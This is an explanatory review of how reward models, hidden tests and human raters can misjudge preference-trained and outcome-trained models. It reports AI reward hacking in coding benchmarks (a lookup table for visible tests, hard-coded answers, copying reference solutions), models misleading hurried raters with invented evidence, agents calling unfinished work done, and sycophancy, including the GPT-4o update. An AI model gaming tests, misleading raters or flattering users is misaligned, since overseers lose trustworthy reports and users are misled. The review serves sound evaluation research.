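A high score from the proxy reward model after training is weak evidence of quality, even on new prompts. Best-of-n sampling selects the response with the highest proxy score for every prompt, including new ones, so it tends to select responses that the proxy overrates.

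A reward model's accuracy on fresh preference pairs, measured before training, only partly predicts the quality of the resulting policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models from one Llama model by reversing different shares of the training labels. Each served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. They compared each proxy's accuracy on a standard test set with how far its policy fell short of one optimized directly against the gold model. The rank correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, and proxies with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

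### Ensembles and repeated rounds of RLHF

One remedy is to combine several proxies in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies. Their gold model had seven billion parameters, and in some runs they reversed 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

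Suppose that four proxies score a bad response at about 2 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 6, while all five score a better response at 2.5. The bad response then has the higher average, 2.8 to 2.5, but the better response has the higher minimum, 2.5 to 2. The better response would also rank first if a large enough penalty for disagreement among the proxies were subtracted from the average.

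In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved final gold scores over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still overoptimized when the labels were noisy, but the lowest-score and penalty methods eliminated overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, those two methods also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which noticeably reduced performance.

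Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less favorable conclusion about ensembles. When a larger reward model judged the summaries, those produced using an ensemble of reward models from different pretraining runs beat the starting policy's 90.0% of the time, against an average of 85.3% for those produced using a single reward model. But no way of combining scores can correct an error that every reward model in the ensemble makes. Training against such an ensemble doubled the length of summaries, and it had also made lists more common in the assistant's answers.

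Another remedy is to collect new preferences on the trained policy's responses, retrain the proxy and optimize again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds of 1,000 instructions each. They used proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters and the same gold model as Coste and colleagues. They repeated most runs with eight random seeds and scored the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions.

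After the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the KL distance passed about 200. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at high distances if each round restarted from the original policy. Training the proxy on data from all rounds worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimization.

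Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing gains of this kind. If their reinforcement learning formula holds in every round, dividing the same total d among k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold score, so going from one round to two adds more than going from three to four. The agreement is only loose because the prediction assumes that each round continues from the last, while Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting the policy.

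### Separate from the proxy, but not from the labels

In all the gold-model experiments above, the gold model is separate from the proxy, so it can detect responses that the proxy overrates. But the gold model also supplied the preference labels, so it is not separate from the preference signal. If it overrates some feature, its labels will favor that feature, the proxy will learn to reward it, and the policy will produce more of it. The gold model will then score the policy higher, and the experiment will record an improvement.

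An example from Gao and colleagues shows that the gold model can be wrong. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten responses, the proxy picked "A sponge", the standard answer, which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 30,000 responses, it picked a sentence describing a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets in water and damages passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55. One riddle doesn't establish that the gold model generally favors technical-sounding explanations, but if it did, we couldn't detect that from its scores.

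Suppose an outcome-trained and a preference-trained model are equally accurate, and the target quality is accuracy. The gold model adds 0.5 to the score of any answer with a thorough-looking explanation, whether or not the answer is correct. If 80% of the preference-trained model's answers contain such an explanation and 20% of the outcome-trained model's do, the preference-trained model scores 0.3 higher on average despite being no more accurate. This happens because preference training encouraged the feature that the gold model overrates, while outcome training did not.

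A reward model trained on different labels is a better evaluator, though it may still share errors with the proxy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized policies against one reward model and evaluated them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but the second model's scores later fell below the first's, a sign of overoptimization. The researchers called these experiments inconclusive because the two reward models might fail in the same ways.

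They also found a failure that would matter in a comparison with an outcome-trained model. Their reward models scored two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One just said "I don't know", and the other was a polished explanation with factual errors, including a total of 270 electors, which is the number needed to win. The polished answer scored much higher. The researchers wrote both answers by hand, so this may happen less often with text from a model than the example suggests.

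Reward models built on the same pretrained model can also share errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues found. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten open reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Two came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Gao and colleagues built their policies, proxies and gold model from the same GPT-3 family, so all three may have shared biases of this kind. Aouad and colleagues reduced this problem by combining a Llama-based gold model with Qwen proxies, but their gold model still labeled the data.

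These problems don't undermine the original experiments, because Gao and colleagues were studying how the gap between a proxy and its source of labels grows under optimization. The gold score is correct by definition for that question. They acknowledge that the setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that similarities among reward models might keep the results from carrying over to human labels. The practice remains common. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), for example, also simulates human preferences with a high-quality reward model, citing the cost of human evaluation. The same question about the source of the labels arises when a general language model or a group of human raters serves as the gold evaluator.

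A gold reward model can still help to choose which version of the preference-trained model to compare with the outcome-trained model. A developer could save checkpoints throughout training and keep the one with the highest gold score, to avoid using an overoptimized version in the comparison. The final comparison would then need a judge that had no part in producing the preference labels.

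## Scoring coding models with visible tests and with hidden tests

A test suite used for evaluation can share errors with an outcome reward, just as a gold reward model can share errors with the preference labels. The usual remedy is to score finished programs with hidden tests instead of the tests that the model trained on or could run while it worked. Hidden tests catch many programs that only appear to work, but they also accept some wrong programs and reject some correct ones. Both errors can affect one arm of the comparison more than the other.

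### How wrong code passes its tests

Suppose a specification asks for the second-largest distinct value in a list. The function below passes the first two tests, which are visible, and fails the third, which is hidden.

```python
def second_largest(values):
    return sorted(values)[-2]
assert second_largest([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert second_largest([10, 40, 30]) == 30
assert second_largest([5, 5, 4]) == 4
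```

The function sorts the list and returns the next-to-last item, so it returns 5 for the third list instead of 4. Neither visible test contains a repeated value, so neither exposes the mistake. A model could also pass the visible tests by special-casing them, with code that returns 2 for the first list and 30 for the second. Or it could leave out a feature that no test covers. If the specification also required an error message for lists with only one distinct value, code without it could still pass all three tests.

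Sometimes a test checks the wrong thing. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a benchmark test that checked only whether compressed data were smaller than a baseline. One agent passed by cutting off the end of the data, which corrupted them.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in outcome rewards. Unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, and answer checks in mathematics by rejecting correct answers. When researchers expanded the tests for the HumanEval exercises 80-fold, pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. The original tests for the MBPP exercises accepted 15.3% of base-model programs that a larger suite rejected, though on inspection only about half of the disputed programs were wrong.

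Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often such errors occur matters less than whether a model can learn to trigger them. In one arithmetic experiment they review, a checker wrongly rewarded responses that contained the trigger "python". The trained model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When an error occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

### Two test suites from one specification

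*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far visible tests overstate the quality of a program. Its 30 tasks range from writing a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference implementation) to writing an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, an agent receives a written specification, starter code and visible tests that each check one feature. It writes code, runs these tests and revises over many steps.

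The hidden tests combine features that the specification requires. For a database, separate visible tests check whether the program can join tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may do all three in one query. The reference implementation passes both suites, so every hidden test can be passed. A task has 59 visible and 93 hidden tests on average.

The team made about 2,000 runs with the coding agents Codex (from OpenAI), Claude Code (from Anthropic), and OpenCode, an open-source agent that ran models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. Scores on the visible tests were close to 100% for both strong and weak models, while scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones under each of three strategies for choosing which draft to revise next.

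The gap also grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference implementation. Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation, however (R² = 0.21).

In one run, visible tests ranked two programs in the wrong order. Codex first wrote a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a 2,900-line table that recognized each visible test program and returned a stored answer. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure kept it because its visible score was higher.

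Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the visible and hidden test scores the reward hacking gap, but much of it has other causes. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed when a test combined them. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. When the team added combinations of features to the visible tests, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. Some combinations were probably just hard to implement.

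Because nearly every visible score is close to 100%, the gap between the visible and hidden scores is roughly 100% minus the hidden score. A smaller gap may therefore only mean that a model is more capable, so the hidden score is more useful for comparing two models.

SpecBench measures agents working with visible tests, not models trained on those tests. The visible tests selected among drafts much as an outcome reward selects among responses in training, and in both cases a program that exploits a hole in the tests can beat a genuine attempt that fails a few of them. The size of the gap between visible and hidden test scores does not carry over to training. The results also don't show whether a model trained on weak tests would look for holes in new ones.

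In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 MBPP exercises, with the same settings and five random seeds each. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other for passing a separate suite of about 105. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on held-out exercises, the version trained with the larger suite scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

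The weak tests had rewarded 2,821 programs that the larger suite rejected, and about 48% of those programs were actually wrong. But the untrained model already made the same mistakes, and training did not make them more common. Using the training reward as the evaluation would have overrated the model, even though training with the weak tests had done it little measurable harm.

The held-out exercises used the same kind of tests as the larger training suite, which could have favored the version trained on that suite. That version barely led, so this bias can't be hiding much harm from training on the weak tests. Zhang limits the finding to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short exercises and 400 training steps.

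### Hidden tests compared with model judges

A language model can also look for exploited tests by reading the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared this method with hidden tests on 154 hard programming-contest problems. The agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each could read, run and edit the visible test files. The team held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents, and people reviewed the solutions that any method flagged.

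Fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks, such as hard-coded answers. Three were heuristics, shortcuts that work on many inputs but not all, such as always returning 0 when the input is large. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case.

Hidden tests also missed some bad solutions. Claude Code wrote three heuristic solutions that passed every test because the suite contained too few inputs that would make them fail. Gabor and colleagues therefore warn against treating a failed hidden test as proof of cheating, or a pass on all of them as proof of a real solution. They add that gaps in the benchmark's own test suites may partly explain why the hidden tests performed poorly.

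Model judges identified cheating more reliably. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and missed no known case, and GPT-4.1 made no errors. The evidence is limited. The dataset contained only 12 confirmed cases, and people did not check most of the solutions that no method had flagged, so these figures could omit exploits that fooled every method.

Judging whether a program is correct is harder than spotting a hard-coded answer. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked coding models whether finished changes to real software projects were correct, and the models were right 53% of the time. They also tended to report a task as done once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake.

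Hidden tests and model judges may disagree without either being wrong. The four honest attempts in EvilGenie still failed to solve their problems within the set limits. They should count against the model if the evaluation is meant to measure functional correctness.

### Errors in hidden tests

Much of the evidence about hidden tests comes from two benchmarks built on real software projects. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the developers fixed it. It then writes a patch, which must pass the tests from the developers' fix. SWE-bench Pro uses the same format for longer tasks in several programming languages.

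Hidden tests often cover only part of the task. Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 patches that had passed the hidden tests of five benchmarks. An AI agent looked for requirements that each patch might violate and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task description required the behavior it checked. By this standard, 34.4% of the patches were wrong. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark whose developers wrote its tests from scratch.

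The number of passing patches an audit finds wrong depends heavily on its standard of proof. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) checked 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from five high-scoring models and confirmed 12 as wrong. Rajan counted a patch only if it behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement and all three model reviews found it wrong, and treats the result as a lower bound. The two audits also covered different models. Together, their results leave the false positive rate on DeepSWE very uncertain.

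Tests can also be stricter than the task description. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description never mentioned.

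For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct patch that used any other name would fail. The audit covered only problems that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the full 500.

A model trained on the original fix can pass such a test by reproducing the name. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for at least some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting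 SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check identified 27.4% as broken, and a separate review by engineers identified 34.1%.

A leak from pretraining should help two versions of the same base model about equally, but a leak during reinforcement learning may help only one. Suppose the outcome-trained model was trained with reinforcement learning on problems from the projects that supply the hidden tests, while the preference-trained model was trained on chat requests. Only the outcome-trained model could then have learned those projects' fixes and naming habits at that stage.

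Models can also find solutions during the evaluation itself. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of those tasks.

Hidden tests that come from the same author or template as the training tests are likely to omit the same things. Zhao and colleagues' study of a C compiler, written by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision, shows how this can raise a score. The compiler was developed using a public suite of more than 900 test programs, and the finished version passed them all. It then passed 83.3% of SpecBench's 299 hidden compiler tests, but 150 of those came from the same public suite. If it passed all 150 again, it passed only about 66% of the other 149.

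Most of the compiler's failures were on invalid programs, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. A C compiler should reject these, but the public suite contained only valid programs, so nothing in development had tested whether this one did. An evaluation that drew all its hidden tests from the public suite would have given the compiler a perfect score.

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, with 23 engineers contributing 404 hours. The most common flaw in the tasks themselves, affecting 141 of them, was a test that required something the instructions never stated. After an engineer corrected an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or solution had to solve the task from the new text. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so the repaired benchmark can show little difference between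 two very strong models. Rajan found that some repaired tasks still accept wrong patches.

Additional tests written by a language model can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which the reference solution failed 61.9% of such tests. Running every new test on a known correct program catches these errors, but it misses tests that require a detail the problem doesn't state if the reference solution happens to include it.

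### Which model hidden tests favor

Hidden tests, like outcome rewards, check whether a program produces the expected results. The outcome-trained model was trained to do this, while the preference-trained model may have learned to write clearer explanations or more readable code, which the tests don't measure. Hidden tests therefore arguably favor the outcome-trained model even when no tests are reused.

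When the goal is to measure functional correctness, a model that writes more correct programs because it was trained to do so deserves a higher score. Its advantage is a bias only if the hidden tests accept more of one model's wrong programs, or reject fewer of its correct ones, than of the other's.

Suppose two models each write correct programs for half of all tasks, and hidden tests accept 10% of the wrong programs from either. The outcome-trained model was trained on tests from similar projects and has learned which function names and error messages they usually require, so the hidden tests reject 10% of its correct programs and 20% of the preference-trained model's. The outcome-trained model then scores 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 50 = 50, and the preference-trained model scores 0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 50 = 45, a difference due entirely to the tests being too strict.

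The audits described above don't show how large this effect is. Yao and colleagues report false positives by benchmark for models from several companies, but they do not compare training methods. A team could run a similar audit on each arm's passing programs to see whether the false positive rates differ. To compare false negatives, engineers would need to examine failed programs from both arms without knowing which model wrote them.

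If the aim is code that a project would accept, hidden tests are not enough, because they don't measure readability or fit with the existing design. Maintainers can judge both by reviewing the patches that pass.

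## Human raters and models trained to please them

Human raters can judge qualities that tests leave out, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is considerate. But preference-trained models are also trained on people's judgments, so raters may approve of whatever such a model has learned to do to win approval. Using new raters who supplied none of the training preferences may not solve this, because they may share the original raters' weaknesses, such as trusting a confident explanation or checking only the easy cases.

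*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports an experiment with paid raters. The raters approved more of the models' answers after reinforcement learning, although hardly more of the answers were correct. Other researchers later found serious flaws in how the team had trained the models. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how raters can fail than of how often ordinary preference training makes them fail.

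### Correctness, approval and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores for a response. Correctness is what the developer wants, and establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit. Human approval is one person's judgment under a time limit. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that judgment.

To measure the gaps between these scores, the team needed tasks with known answers. The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions on passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model received a question with two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. Several people working without a time limit had already determined the right answer. The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with about 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

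The team used two models with seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They trained each model first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. They ran the reading experiment twice, once with a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments about reading questions, and once with a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

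For programming, the team had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest APPS tests. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between raters. Full correctness predicted those verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

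Thirty-five raters judged the reading answers and ten judged the programs. The reading raters were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. The programming raters were students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. The team had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, and dropped those who did badly or worked carelessly in a practice round.

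Raters had three minutes for each reading answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They didn't know which model had written a response. A correct verdict on a reading answer earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. For programs, pay ranged from $9 for a fully confident correct verdict to $1 for a fully confident wrong one. This gave raters a reason to judge correctness instead of rewarding responses they liked.

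### More approval without more correct answers

For each run, raters judged the model's outputs on 250 questions before and after reinforcement learning. Correctness barely improved, while approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points. In the table, the error rate is the share of raters' verdicts that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of outputs that raters accepted on questions that both models got wrong.

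| Run | Training reward | Rise in approval | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading | General reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | Two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. In programming, their approval and error rates both rose by about 14 points. Approving a correct program lowers the error rate, while approving a wrong one raises it. Because correctness hardly changed, almost all the extra approvals must have been for wrong programs.

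The programming figures show how large this bias could be in a comparison. Suppose two models each write correct programs for half of all problems, and raters accept 80% of the correct programs from either. Raters also accept 29.6% of the first model's wrong programs and 47.9% of the second's, the rates from before and after reinforcement learning. The first model's approval rate is then 54.8% and the second's 64.0%, a gap of 9 points between equally accurate models. The first model would have to be correct on about 68% of problems to match the second's approval rate.

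Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so the result did not come from a few gullible raters. Raters also did not try less hard on the trained model's programs. They spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, rewarding reading answers only if they were right and programs only if they passed every test. This outcome training, with its strong check, made the models more correct, but on a subset of 160 questions, raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. Training did not reward the reading model for explaining its answers well, and raters often found its arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure, which did not count as approval. In programming, raters became more confident, and their confidence better matched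 whether the programs were correct.

This is close to the comparison between outcome and preference training, and judging by human approval would have led to the wrong conclusion. Approval rose much more for the models trained on imitations of human judgment than for the models trained on correctness, although only those trained on correctness had clearly improved at the task.

### How wrong answers got past the raters

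In the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after reinforcement learning, but raters found the evidence invented after training more convincing. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics about economic benefits, and a rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters could easily spot. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

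In programming, the initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of a rater's tests. The trained model wrote fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so raters found its code harder to follow and relied more on testing. It also made fewer of the mistakes raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

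In one example, the initial model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, while the trained model's program passed only 26.8%. The initial model's program put its key step in a short, clearly named function, which let raters find the error. The trained model's program used nested loops and conditions. It passed every test that raters wrote, and they approved it.

The programming reward was itself an outcome reward, because it checked programs by running tests. The team chose those tests to imitate raters, but a developer with a weak test suite could create much the same reward by accident. A person who then reviews the model's programs with a few simple tests may repeat the suite's errors. Weak tests did hardly any measurable damage in Zhang's experiment, but the APPS problems are harder, and the team deliberately picked the easiest tests.

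None of the raters' own tests appeared in training, but those tests and the training reward relied on the same shortcut of checking small, simple inputs. In the reading task, the shared shortcut was judging an argument by how plausible it sounded. Keeping raters away from the training data does not prevent this overlap, so a developer also has to ask how the raters will check the work.

### Flaws in the training setup

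In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, written for the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code. They first reproduced the rising reward and slightly falling accuracy in the reading task with the general reward model. But each of their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A for some models and B for others. The starting model supplied with the code already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

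The cause appeared to be missing text. The code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it classified about 86 to 88% of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. Neither reward model received the passage, only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. Since the model usually lacked the information to find the right answer and the reward models had no passage to check it against, persuasive writing was one of the few things training could still improve.

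The researchers then fixed this run by giving both the model and the reward model the full passage and having the model reason before choosing an answer. Fitting the full passage required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which accepts longer text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original run it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than guessing, though accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

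According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team considers the limited information a deliberate part of the design, because people with little time can't check a long text either. Simulating that limit is reasonable, but the original paper does not mention it and describes the training as standard RLHF. A developer using preference training would normally make sure the model could read the document it was answering questions about.

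The repaired run weakens the claim that ordinary preference training makes models better at misleading people without making them more correct, but it doesn't show that raters are reliable. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and its original result still stands. Qualified people with a financial incentive accepted up to 70% of the wrong answers they saw. The repair also covered only one of the three runs. Nobody has measured whether raters would recognize the repaired model's accuracy gain or how they would treat its remaining mistakes.

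The programming result has a less serious version of the same flaw. The code shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which could partly explain why raters found the programs hard to read. The limit seems less likely to explain why wrong programs passed the raters' simple tests, since the reward itself consisted of two simple tests.

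### Time limits, tools and newer models

Raters had three minutes for the reading task, but a passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. They used the full three minutes and were wrong more than 40% of the time even before reinforcement learning. The people who wrote the answer key had no time limit, and the experiment treated the answers they agreed on as correct. The study is therefore evidence that hurried raters are unreliable, but it doesn't show that human judgment is unreliable in general.

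Wen and colleagues note, however, that the crowd feedback companies use to train and compare models often comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each judgment. The experiment's screened raters, who had three to ten minutes and were paid for accuracy, were a fairly strong panel by comparison. The experiment did not vary the time limit, so it doesn't show how much more time raters would need to eliminate the extra false positives.

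Giving raters tools does not guarantee better verdicts. The programming raters could run any test, and their false positive rate still rose by 18 points. A tool that supplied difficult inputs or checked quotations against the passage might have helped more, because it would have done checks that raters tended to skip. Professional reviewers have more relevant experience and usually more time, but they can also disagree or overlook errors.

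The two models in the study were small and are now old. A current model would answer many more of these questions correctly, so raters would have fewer mistakes to miss. But the remaining mistakes would probably be harder to find, and a stronger model would give more convincing arguments for them. We can't tell from the original experiment which effect is larger.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern on other tasks. It measures four kinds of misleading language in a model before and after preference training: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%, and all four kinds of misleading language became more frequent on the Marketplace benchmark. The study did not measure how often raters accepted wrong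 answers, so it supports the general concern but does not replicate the error rates.

### Raters' preference for agreement

Some rating errors have less to do with time than with people's tendency to like responses that agree with them. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tends to seek approval by agreeing with people. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origins in preference data. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train assistants and used GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used logistic regression to predict people's choices from those features.

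The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the features that best predicted people's choices. People also favored truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Even a small preference can matter because training can amplify it, much as it made lists far more common in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

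Sharma and colleagues then tested raters on 266 common misconceptions. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One reply agreed persuasively, and another explained why the user was wrong. To make the agreeing replies as convincing as possible, the team generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, scored a reply that agreed with a user's misconception above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions tested. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Five crowd workers judged each pair of replies, and they also usually chose the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

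These crowd workers were not the users who held the mistaken belief, so flattery is unlikely to explain their errors. They had no internet access, and they chose wrongly because the false reply persuaded them. Using raters who did not write the prompts can make agreement less appealing, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to resist a well-written falsehood.

The effect on trained models was less consistent. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to what users liked and to repeat their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from that training to select the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the selected responses repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed. A team comparing two models should measure sycophancy in both,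 since the outcome-trained model may have inherited it from the same starting point.

*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the gold reward model experiments. Schulman thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, especially when that person is an ordinary user. Products that collect ratings from their users have this setup.

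### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too agreeable. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update passed the company's evaluations.

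The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, users' stored memories and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the company ran its usual evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two responses, and usage. The users in the test seemed to like the new model.

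Some of OpenAI's expert testers who had spent time talking with the model said its behavior felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior discouraged it. The company gave the favorable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions.

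The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit it. On Monday the company began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test used new conversations and real people, but its evaluator was not independent because thumbs-up clicks were part of both the reward and the evaluation. If users click thumbs-up more often when a model agrees with them, training will make the model more agreeable and the test will show an improvement.

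Users' short-term reactions may also differ from what they want over time. In its April 29 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user may enjoy an encouraging reply today and next month regret the decision it encouraged, which feedback clicked on the day of the conversation can't capture.

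An average can also hide a serious failure in one kind of conversation. Lambert suggests that the new version may have been a better assistant for most requests and failed mainly at personal reflection and debate. If so, users in the A/B test could have judged their own conversations correctly even though the update was unsafe to release. OpenAI had not treated deeply personal advice as a main concern, and later admitted that this use had become much more common than a year before.

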